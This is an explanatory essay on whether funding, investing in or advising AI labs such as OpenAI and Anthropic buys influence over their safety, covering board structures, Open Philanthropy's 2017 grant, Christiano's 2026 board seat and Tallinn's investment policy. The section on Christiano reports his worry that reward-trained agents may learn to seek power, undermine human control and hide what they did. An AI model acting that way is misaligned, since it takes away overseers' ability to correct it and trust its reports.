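# Funding or Advising an AI Lab to Influence Its Safety

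## How funders and advisers get a say in an AI lab

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a San Francisco lab that was then a nonprofit and was trying to build advanced artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy considered such AI a possible cause of a global catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Safety was not the lab's main focus, and Open Philanthropy noted in its public write-up, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), that most of the lab's work went into advancing the state of the art.

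Money given to an AI lab pays for researchers and computers, which may bring the danger closer if the danger is rapid progress in AI. Open Philanthropy accepted this risk when it made its grant to OpenAI because it expected the partnership to do more good than the money alone. Other people with the same fear have funded or advised OpenAI and two more labs: DeepMind, which began in London in 2010 and which Google bought in 2014, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021. People who share the fear disagree about whether this is wise. Some would take a seat at any lab that offers one. Others invest mainly to crowd out investors who do not care about safety, and plan to spend the returns on safety work. A third group thinks people who fear the technology should stay outside the companies building it.

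### Direct effect, influence effect and counterfactual

Suppose a village has one school minibus, and its driver goes too fast. A worried parent gives the operator £5,000 and gets a place on the committee that sets the driving rules. The operator spends the money on a second bus, so twice as many children now travel too fast. This is the direct effect, or what the money itself does. Some months later, the committee fits speed limiters to both buses because the parent pressed for them. This is the influence effect, the change that happens because the giver has a say.

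Judging the gift means comparing both effects with what would have happened if the parent had declined (the counterfactual). If a bank would have lent the operator £5,000 the following week, the gift was replaceable and added little traffic, because the second bus was coming anyway. Likewise, if the insurer was about to insist on the limiters, the parent's place on the committee changed nothing.

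The direct effect of funding an AI lab is more computing power, more staff, or more time before the lab must raise funds again. An adviser who gives no money has no direct effect in this sense, but a respected adviser's name may still help the lab recruit people or reassure critics.

### Grants, shares and kinds of company

A grant is a gift for a purpose. The donor gets no ownership, return or vote, so any say comes from a separate agreement. Open Philanthropy stressed that its $30 million grant to OpenAI was not an investment and that it held no ownership stake in OpenAI. An investor buys shares, and the proceeds from selling them could one day pay for safety research.

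Shares usually carry both a claim on a company's value and a vote in electing its directors, but a company can separate the two, as Anthropic has. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with the same financial rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They therefore have a financial stake in Anthropic but almost no say in who runs it.

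OpenAI separates ownership from control in another way. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the business when it reorganised in October 2025, and its controlling nonprofit held 26%. Only the nonprofit appoints directors.

Directors' duties depend on the kind of organisation. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its mission. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account of the company's own governance, notes that only shareholders have these rights. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, directors of an ordinary company may weigh other people's interests only so far as this serves the shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t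 Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

A public benefit corporation falls between the two. It is a for-profit company, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

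The duty is real but hard to enforce. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue over a poor balance. Only shareholders can, and they need to hold at least 2% of the company between them or, if it trades on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million where that is less. Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a financing deal that would raise two investors' holding from about 25% of a company to nearly 85%. The court held that directors selling control of a public benefit corporation need not aim simply at the best price for shareholders, and it dismissed the claims against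 them. (Simmerman had earlier helped Anthropic to design its governance.)

This corporate form legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit in a particular decision, but very little obliges them to do so. Anthropic similarly concluded in 2023 that the law permitted its directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them answerable to the public.

### Ways to get a say, from strongest to weakest

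**A controlling board.** Whoever controls the board can replace the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and OpenAI states that the Foundation can replace them at any time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not oppose the reorganisation, lists acts that need the Foundation's written approval. These include changing the company's mission, selling the company and creating new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation has no shareholders who could vote out its own directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise it on the public's behalf.

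The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. Under commitments set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, a stricter rule than the usual three-way balance. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the chief executive or a delegate still makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, which the committee can then veto. At the reorganisation, every Foundation director except the committee's chair also sat on the board of the company the Foundation controls.

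**A trust that appoints directors.** Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Its single special share, Class T, lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the company's IPO filing that denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the board and the company's leadership, and the company must notify them before certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026).

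Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. But the original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. By Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust.

**One board seat.** A single director attends meetings, reads the board's papers, questions the executives and casts one vote, but the other directors can outvote them on everything. Whoever elects a director can normally remove them. Before Anthropic's public offering, for instance, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and investors holding voting preferred shares elected one, according to loops's reconstruction. On a nonprofit board, the other directors usually hold the power of removal. Directors owe their legal duties to the organisation they direct,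 so a funder's representative cannot simply carry out the funder's wishes. As an OpenAI director in 2017, Karnofsky was also to oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director, and planned to visit about once a week.

**Voting shares.** Shareholders vote on directors and on certain large decisions, and otherwise have to wait. They learn what the company reports to its investors, which for a public benefit corporation includes a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. Nobody can dismiss a shareholder, but a vote can be worth very little. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a jointly owned company, one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and new share issues cannot dilute it. All the Class A holders divide the other 49.9%. In the filing, as Lichtenberg reports, Anthropic warned them that they "generally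 will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in that company for 90 days. (Share letters have no fixed meaning. Class N carries no votes at Anthropic, while at OpenAI it is the class that gives the Foundation control.)

**Board observers.** A board observer may attend meetings and speak but not vote. Observers can be as well informed as directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the directors regularly receive, along with any further material they get on safety. An observer's rights come from a contract or another office and end when that contract or office ends. Kolter's position is unusually strong because it rests on commitments to two attorneys general and his committee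 has its own veto. An investor's observer would typically only receive the board's papers and have a chance to object.

**An advisory role.** Members of an advisory council, like individual advisers, have no vote and usually no legal right to see anything. The company chooses what to show them and can let the appointment lapse. When OpenAI named Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, as a senior counsellor in November 2026, it described the job as working with its leadership and outside partners to advise on national security. A company may listen closely to such an adviser but is not obliged to.

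**Informal access.** Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with its staff. He never invested in the lab, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). Meetings like these confer no rights, and either side can stop them.

This order is based on legal rights, and influence in practice may differ. For example, a chief executive may trust an old friend more than a director who routinely loses board votes.

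### What counts as a safety outcome

A seat or a written promise improves safety only if it leads the lab to do something differently. In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to ask, at each review, whether its partnership with OpenAI had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

The clearest difference a funder or adviser can make is to get the lab to delay or change a decision, such as holding back a model until it passes further tests. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. That delay would count as an outcome, but crediting an investor with it requires evidence that the investor's influence caused it. New safeguards also count, such as tighter security around a model or limits on what it will help users do. So does a larger share of staff and computing power for safety research, if the work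 would not have happened otherwise. A lab can also publish evidence of risk that it might have kept to itself, which helps regulators and rival labs.

All of these matter because they may lower the odds of a catastrophe. Nobody can observe those odds directly, and the visible outcomes are imperfect stand-ins. For example, a lab might double its safety staff while tripling the speed at which it builds more dangerous systems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

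### The main cases

Most of the direct evidence comes from six arrangements. Besides Tallinn, Karnofsky and Christiano, they involve Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy; and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The amount of money given is a poor guide to the influence received. FTX gave by far the most and got no vote. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, who contributed expertise, would have a vote as a director of the Foundation and a place on the committee that can halt a release.

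| Who | Lab | What they gave | What say they got | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | Early investment | A board seat | Between 2010 and 2014 |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | Donations of roughly $40 million | Co-chair of the nonprofit's board | 2015 to 2018 |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | Grant of $30 million over three years | A board seat for Karnofsky, with joint oversight of safety and governance work | From 2017 |
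| Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic | Investments in a $124 million funding round, which Tallinn led | Shares; neither took a board seat | 2021 |
| FTX | Anthropic | Investment of about $500 million | Non-voting shares and no board seat | 2022 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Expertise | Foundation director, member of the Safety and Security Committee, non-voting observer on the company's board | From September 2026 |

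## The case for taking the seat

People who favour taking a seat expect a handful of companies to make most of the decisions that determine how safe advanced AI will be. They want someone who takes the risks seriously to be present for those decisions, even if that means paying for some of the company's other work.

Open Philanthropy made this argument in 2017 for its grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. The grant was general support, which the lab could spend on anything. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader grant instead. It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". General support makes more sense for a donor who wants a say over the whole lab than for one who only wants more safety research and could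 fund that directly.

### Why get close to a leading lab

Open Philanthropy was looking for private organizations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, its term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They also had to be advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI, and concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind fit best. It was unsure whether a third lab, Vicarious, met the criteria because Vicarious published too little about its work.

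With so few candidates, funders rarely had a chance to get close to one. Karnofsky explained the difficulty at a public event in June 2017, according to a transcript from GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy had just separated. He said funders know how to build up an academic field because they can give grants to professors. But many of the best people and most of the prestige in AI were in industry, and a charity could not make a grant to Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, though it could make one to OpenAI.

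Open Philanthropy cared most about the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. If that happened, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence over events than groups that only work on reducing risk. The forecast about OpenAI's importance has come true. Open Philanthropy also thought that safety researchers might need to work inside such labs, especially if industry pulled ahead of universities, and that the labs would help shape the policy debate once transformative AI looked close.

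Open Philanthropy also distrusted long-range plans, including its own, because it found it very hard to predict anything more than ten years ahead. A grant for one line of research is useful only if that line turns out to matter. If a donor in 2017 had funded a long study of how to make game-playing AI safe, and the lab had then switched to language models, the study would have covered the wrong kind of system. A director would have been there for the switch and could have asked what new safety work it required.

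The last part of the argument is that safety research at an admired lab was less likely to become disreputable among scientists. Few senior scientists worked on AI safety in 2017, and Karnofsky described a chicken-and-egg problem in which junior researchers avoid a topic that no senior researcher works on, while senior researchers already have their own interests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018), a careers charity with a podcast, he also drew on the history of philanthropy to warn that promoters of nanotechnology, and he believed of cryonics too, had created hype without building strong ties to scientists, and had made some topics almost impossible to work on in universities.

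Karnofsky could already point to work that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had just published from OpenAI, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip, and the system inferred the goal from those choices. Karnofsky counted this as safety research because the goals people care about most are often the hardest to write down as a formula.

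### How small a chance was enough

Open Philanthropy could make this case without thinking the grant would probably succeed. Karnofsky called the OpenAI grant "a big risky swing" and compared Open Philanthropy's approach to venture capital, where an investor can accept nine failures out of ten if the tenth bet pays for the rest.

In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, an onstage conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Karnofsky described a benchmark for grants meant to protect the long-term future. Open Philanthropy guessed that it could spend more than $10 billion on technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly, at a cost of about $245 trillion for each human extinction prevented. At that rate, a $30 million grant would be worth making if it lowered the chance of extinction by only about one in eight million.

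Karnofsky called the estimate "really wild" and did not apply it to OpenAI, but it suggests why someone who reasons this way would hardly care about the price of the seat. By the same arithmetic, a grant that raised the chance of extinction by one in eight million would be bad even if it cost nothing. The argument therefore depends on whether the influence does more good than the money does harm, and very little on the size of the grant.

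### The worry about speeding AI up

At the June 2017 event, someone who had heard a good deal of concern that OpenAI might contribute to a bad outcome asked whether Karnofsky shared it. He did not deny having concerns. He said Open Philanthropy's aim was more to get "the shape of this organization to be partly determined by our input" than to speed up OpenAI as it stood.

He also rejected the idea that safety and capabilities are in a race. He thought safety research becomes easier as powerful AI gets closer, and he doubted the value of ten years of pure safety research before any progress in capabilities. In his view, much of the benefit of early safety work came from building a community of people used to thinking about the problem. Working with a major lab would help build that community, and he thought this mattered more than slightly faster progress in capabilities.

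If Karnofsky was right, a grant that makes powerful AI arrive sooner may do less harm than it seems to, because the lost time comes from the early years, when safety researchers can achieve little. But this holds only if the grant shortens only those early years. If it also speeds up the race later on, it takes time from the period he considered most useful for safety research.

Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy consulted people who were likely to object. It discussed the pros and cons with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first to work on AI risk. Karnofsky said that consulting them did not automatically make the decision right.

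### What Karnofsky meant to press for

As a director, Karnofsky expected to argue for three things:

- work on alignment, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, as far as there was promising work to do
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause in future
- a focus on high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with outside groups that worried about AI risk. These aims were modest, and Open Philanthropy did not list any demand that the lab slow down or hold anything back.

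One reason for taking the seat may be that the two organisations seemed to agree by March 2017. When OpenAI started, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI later wrote that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and by March 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement. It expected new disagreements to appear, but considered that a point in favour of the partnership, because two organisations with the same values and different assumptions could learn from each other.

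Open Philanthropy was also comfortable because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. It saw drawbacks in providing most of an organisation's budget. The organisation would come to depend on the donor and answer mainly to it, and other people would hold the donor responsible for whatever the organisation did. The donor would then have to choose between giving guidance that no other funder balanced and leaving the organisation with almost no accountability. However, a donor has less leverage over a lab with other funders, because losing that donor would hurt the lab less.

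### How Open Philanthropy planned to judge the result

Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would decide whether to renew the grant. It would look for concrete differences in what OpenAI did, and ask whether the lab was still one of the few leading research groups and how far its leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks.

Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing those risks, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. The "and/or" makes this test lenient. If OpenAI had been a positive force all along, the grant could have passed even if Karnofsky's presence had changed nothing.

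The grant page linked to no later review as of July 2025, and no public version of the three-year review is known. The remaining public record is mostly Karnofsky's own comments.

### Karnofsky's later defence

In 2018 Karnofsky still listed the OpenAI grant among those he was excited about. In January 2023 he defended it when Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked about the risk that some of Open Philanthropy's giving had done harm. Karnofsky accepted part of the criticism, saying that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

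But he disagreed that the grant had done more harm than good, though he added "I don't know". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from the lab, since much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

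Karnofsky was right to separate the two questions, but doing so weakens his other point. Even if OpenAI is better than the company that would have replaced it, the grant deserves credit only if it helped OpenAI survive or become more careful. Defending the grant therefore requires evidence of what changed because he was on the board. In that answer, he said the seat had brought benefits but named no decision it had changed. Directors often have to keep board business confidential, which may explain the omission, but outsiders still have little to check.

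Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic as an employee in 2025, partly because there was so much useful work to do. In an interview that October, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see done, such as training deceptive AI models to learn how to detect deception, and preventing anyone from building secret loyalties into a model. This fits his 2017 claim that safety research would become easier as AI advanced. It is weaker support for funding a lab in exchange for a board seat, since an employee can do such work without funding the lab or sitting on its board.

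### Christiano's case in 2026

Paul Christiano was one of the OpenAI researchers advising Open Philanthropy in 2017. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led the lab's alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, he was also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. In that government role, he was to stay out of all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI.

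Open Philanthropy had been planning for a distant and uncertain future. Christiano wrote that a catastrophic loss of control over AI could come very soon, and put the risk at 15% over three years. His first reason was that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be capable of this within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Once it happened, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

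Christiano's second reason concerned how companies train AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on their own. Developers reward agents for success, so the agents learn to get as much reward as they can. An agent might therefore learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done, if doing so tends to increase its reward. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that the danger was more than theoretical.

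Christiano did not believe the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, but he joined because he thought developers could do a lot without waiting for governments or rivals. They can strengthen their safeguards, slow down where necessary, publish evidence about the risks and how well their safeguards work, and help develop shared safety standards. "If OpenAI rises to the occasion", he wrote, "we could significantly reduce risk."

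In that sentence, Christiano described what OpenAI could do, without predicting that it would. He was encouraged that the other committee members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders were taking the problem seriously. But he thought that reaching an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. On this view, even complete success at OpenAI would only reduce the danger and make agreement easier to reach.

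### A seat that comes without money

The Foundation's announcement mentions no donation or investment connected to Christiano's appointment, and Christiano said on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that he held no OpenAI shares. His appointment therefore had no direct effect on the lab's resources, so the main objection to the 2017 grant does not apply to it.

In 2026, Christiano's reputation as a safety researcher could still make the lab look more trustworthy. The Foundation's announcement described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". Open Philanthropy had hoped for the reverse in 2017, that an admired lab would make safety research more respectable. Christiano said that joining was no endorsement, which may limit the benefit to the lab, but he cannot control what other people conclude from his presence.

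The counterfactual is also different, because it depends on who would have been the director instead and whether that person would have noticed the same problems and pressed as hard. One reader asked Christiano what would now get done that had not been done before.

Christiano's route to influence is also more direct than Karnofsky's was. Karnofsky hoped to shape a young lab's priorities through regular visits and discussion. Christiano sits on a committee that can halt a release, so he may be able to change an important decision by persuading a few colleagues.

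### What has to go right

A seat is worth having only if the lab stays among the few that matter. Open Philanthropy recognised this when it made the lab's standing one of its review questions. A funder who worries about speeding up AI therefore cannot solve the problem by choosing a weaker lab, where a seat would be worth little.

The influence also has to last until the important decisions are made. Open Philanthropy justified its grant partly by what might happen within 20 years, but committed money for only three. Karnofsky later described the seat as lasting "a few years" at a crucial early time for the lab. Early influence can matter much later only if it produces something lasting, such as a rule that future leaders keep or a research team that survives. If Christiano's forecast is right, the biggest decisions may instead come while he is on the board, but he will have very little time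 to prepare for them.

The lab's leaders have to be willing to listen, unless the newcomer has the power to overrule them. The 2017 grant relied heavily on the leaders' goodwill. In June 2017, Karnofsky said OpenAI's founders had "genuinely really good intentions" and were willing to give up profits for them, and Open Philanthropy considered the leadership "highly value-aligned". A bet like this can fail when the leaders change or commercial pressure grows. Christiano can rely more on the committee's formal powers, but readers of his statement questioned whether these would work in practice. One pointed out that most of the danger may come from training a model and using it inside the company, before anyone has to decide whether to release it.

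Directors also need to hear the truth. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that people laugh at a philanthropist's jokes whether or not they are funny, because almost everyone hopes for money now or later. He was talking about grant-making in general, but a funder on a lab's board can easily have the same problem, especially when the lab's grant is up for renewal. A director who brings no money has an advantage, because staff may still want to impress them but have no grant to lose by being frank.

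Finally, the director has to be prepared to resign and explain why. One LessWrong commenter considered it unethical to do technical work for OpenAI, yet found Christiano's new role defensible and trusted him to leave and say so publicly if that changed. Public resignation may be the only real threat a director has if the others keep outvoting them. The threat works better if people outside the lab are free to respond. Another commenter suggested that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions, giving up some of their public voice, while others remain fully independent. Christiano thinks the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify. That requires both independent people to check the behaviour and a lab that publishes enough for them to do so.

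## The case for displacing careless investors and spending the returns on safety

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 but did not join its board. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023. By then he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. If a company is selling a fixed number of shares, any that Tallinn buys cannot go to someone indifferent to the danger.

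By September 2025, Tallinn summed up his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He thought Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded that campaigns on AI risk, followed similar policies.

Tallinn's policy could do good even if he never changed a decision at Anthropic, as long as his profits paid for enough useful work elsewhere. This distinguishes the argument from the case for taking a seat, although both can involve funding a lab.

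The policy rests on three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that an investor who cares about safety presses a company less hard for profit. The second is that such an investor has some influence over what the company does. The third is that AI investments pay best in the futures where AI moves fastest, which is when safety work most needs money.

### Less pressure for profit, and some voice

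Suppose a lab wants to raise $100 million and has plenty of willing investors. If a safety-minded investor supplies $30 million, the others supply only $70 million. The lab can buy the same number of computers, but fewer of its owners are pushing for quick sales. If the lab instead takes the $30 million on top of the $100 million, the investor has displaced nobody and given the lab more to spend.

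Even successful displacement may just move the problem to another lab, because the investors who missed out still have their $30 million and can put it into a less careful rival.

Tallinn's impression in 2025 was that Anthropic's founders had not wanted venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, they had reason to prefer investors like him, but they also deserve some of the credit, since they might have resisted pressure from ordinary investors too.

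The effect is hard to sustain as a company grows. Google bought DeepMind outright in 2014, so Tallinn's shares there no longer kept anyone else out. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Seven technology companies, including Google, bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and five of them already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. All of these are non-voting Class N shares, so Anthropic's voting rules now limit such investors' power much more than the shares Tallinn and Moskovitz bought in 2021 do.

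Anthropic's spending commitments also create pressure for profit, so it would need a great deal of revenue even if its investors were patient. Zinner reports that the company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026.

The policy's two aims also conflict. An investor normally has to sell the shares to spend the profits on safety, and the buyer may be the kind of careless investor the policy was meant to displace.

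The claim that investors gain a voice in the lab is closer to the argument for taking a board seat, though a voice offers less influence than a seat. Tallinn argued for putting someone he trusted on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz served as a board observer.

### Profits that arrive when they are needed

Mission hedging means choosing investments that gain value when the investor's cause needs more money. For example, a charity that helps flood victims might own shares in a company that makes pumps, because the shares go up in wet years, when more people need help. In 2025, Tallinn gave this reason for his policy, saying that he gives more when he is richer and that his giving is more necessary in worlds where AI progresses faster.

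A small example shows why investing in an AI lab to fund safety work can do more good than an ordinary investment with the same average return. Suppose slow and fast AI progress are equally likely. A donor can hold general shares that will be worth $20 million either way, or shares in an AI lab that will be worth $4 million if progress is slow and $36 million if it is fast. Suppose also that $1 million of safety work does three times as much good if progress is fast, because the danger is closer and others have less time to deal with it.

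| | Slow AI | Fast AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each $1 million | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Value of general shares | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Value of AI lab shares | $4 million | $36 million | $20 million |
| Total good from general shares | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Total good from AI lab shares | 4 | 108 | 56 |

Both portfolios are worth $20 million on average, but the AI shares do 40% more good. If R is the value of the portfolio in millions and V is the good that each million does, the average total is

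E[R × V] = E[R] × E[V] + Cov(R, V).

E means the average across the two futures. Cov, the covariance, is positive when R and V tend to be high together. For the general shares, the covariance is zero, so the total is 20 × 2 = 40. For the AI shares, it is 16, which raises the total to 56. The AI shares' average return could be more than a quarter lower and the donor would still come out ahead.

The result depends on money being more useful when AI moves fast, which may not be true. Training researchers takes years, and some experiments cannot be hurried. If each $1 million did only half a unit of good in the fast future, the general shares would do 15 units of good on average and the AI shares only 11. Other donors may also be rich in that future. Anthropic's founders and staff hold shares that rise along with Tallinn's, so if they all fund safety work at once, the best projects may already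 have enough money.

The example also assumes that the donor's choice has no effect on how fast AI moves. The pump company does not cause floods, but an AI lab may use an investor's money to speed up AI. The lab gets that money only if the investor buys new shares from it, rather than existing shares from another investor. Zinner makes the same distinction about Anthropic's first days on the stock market, when trades between investors did not change how much the company had raised.

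Someone who wanted only the hedge could therefore buy a lab's shares from existing shareholders, or invest in a listed chipmaker that would also profit from fast progress. Tallinn and Moskovitz instead bought into a round that gave Anthropic, then a new lab, $124 million. To defend that investment, they also need to show that Anthropic would have raised the money without them, which Tallinn believes.

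A mission hedger should be happy to lose money if the loss comes from a fall in the risk being hedged. If governments stopped the development of more powerful AI, Tallinn's Anthropic shares would probably fall sharply, but he would also have much less need for the profits. He can therefore consistently own the shares and campaign for a halt.

### Tallinn's changing judgement

Tallinn had been worried about AI since a four-hour conversation in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He met Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, through the institute, and got in touch immediately when he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. He told Semafor that he had doubts even then. It was good to have a lab that focused on safety, he said, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed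 up the race.

He also worried that investing would look like approval. He discussed this with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the institute, around the time he invested, and went ahead.

By April 2023, Tallinn thought his approach had not worked. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and Tallinn was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. In his view, people at the labs expressed concern in private but avoided any public step that would deal with the problem. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

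The missing signatures are weak evidence, because a company could refuse to sign and still be careful. Tallinn's larger worry was that the leading labs were moving so fast that even conscientious ones could no longer keep AI under control. He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he was not sure that it or anyone else should be building such systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models.

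In September 2025 he defended the investment in replies to a critic on LessWrong. He said that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start otherwise. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, though he allowed that the difference might still show up later. He also conceded that safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

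The critic asked whether the safety work Tallinn had paid for made up for the extra competition. Tallinn agreed that this was an open question. "Sign uncertainty sucks," he wrote, meaning that it is unpleasant not to know whether your actions do more good than harm. He said the same problem came up repeatedly when his advisers discussed grants.

These replies mostly address a different claim from his 2023 verdict. In 2023 he concluded that investors like him had not made the labs behave safely enough. In 2025 he argued mainly that Anthropic would have had the money anyway and that his profits could pay for safety work. Someone can consistently believe that the steering failed and that the investment was still worth making, though the second claim is much smaller than the one he started with.

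In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He thought AI was improving exponentially because it was helping to build more AI, and said "that process needs to stop", though people could keep using current models during a moratorium. As a step in the right direction, he pointed to the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. He had once hoped that careful investors would encourage this kind of restraint.

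Moskovitz has reached a similar position. He told *The New York Times* in a statement that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He thought that Anthropic and every other leading lab should slow down.

### What the early stakes became worth

Anthropic listed its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026). The size of Tallinn's stake is not public, but estimates of his total wealth give some idea of it. Äripäev, an Estonian business newspaper, valued his assets at just over €10 billion in its 2026 list of the country's richest people. One of the list's compilers said that Anthropic accounted for most of them. After Anthropic set its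 listing price, Äripäev's Russian-language sister paper, Деловые ведомости, raised the figure to €15.5 billion, or about $17 billion, in *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026).

Tallinn has not turned most of this fortune into cash. By Zinner's account, existing shareholders together sold only about $2 billion of stock in the listing. Even if all those shares had been Tallinn's, he would have kept most of his fortune. Its value will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price until he sells.

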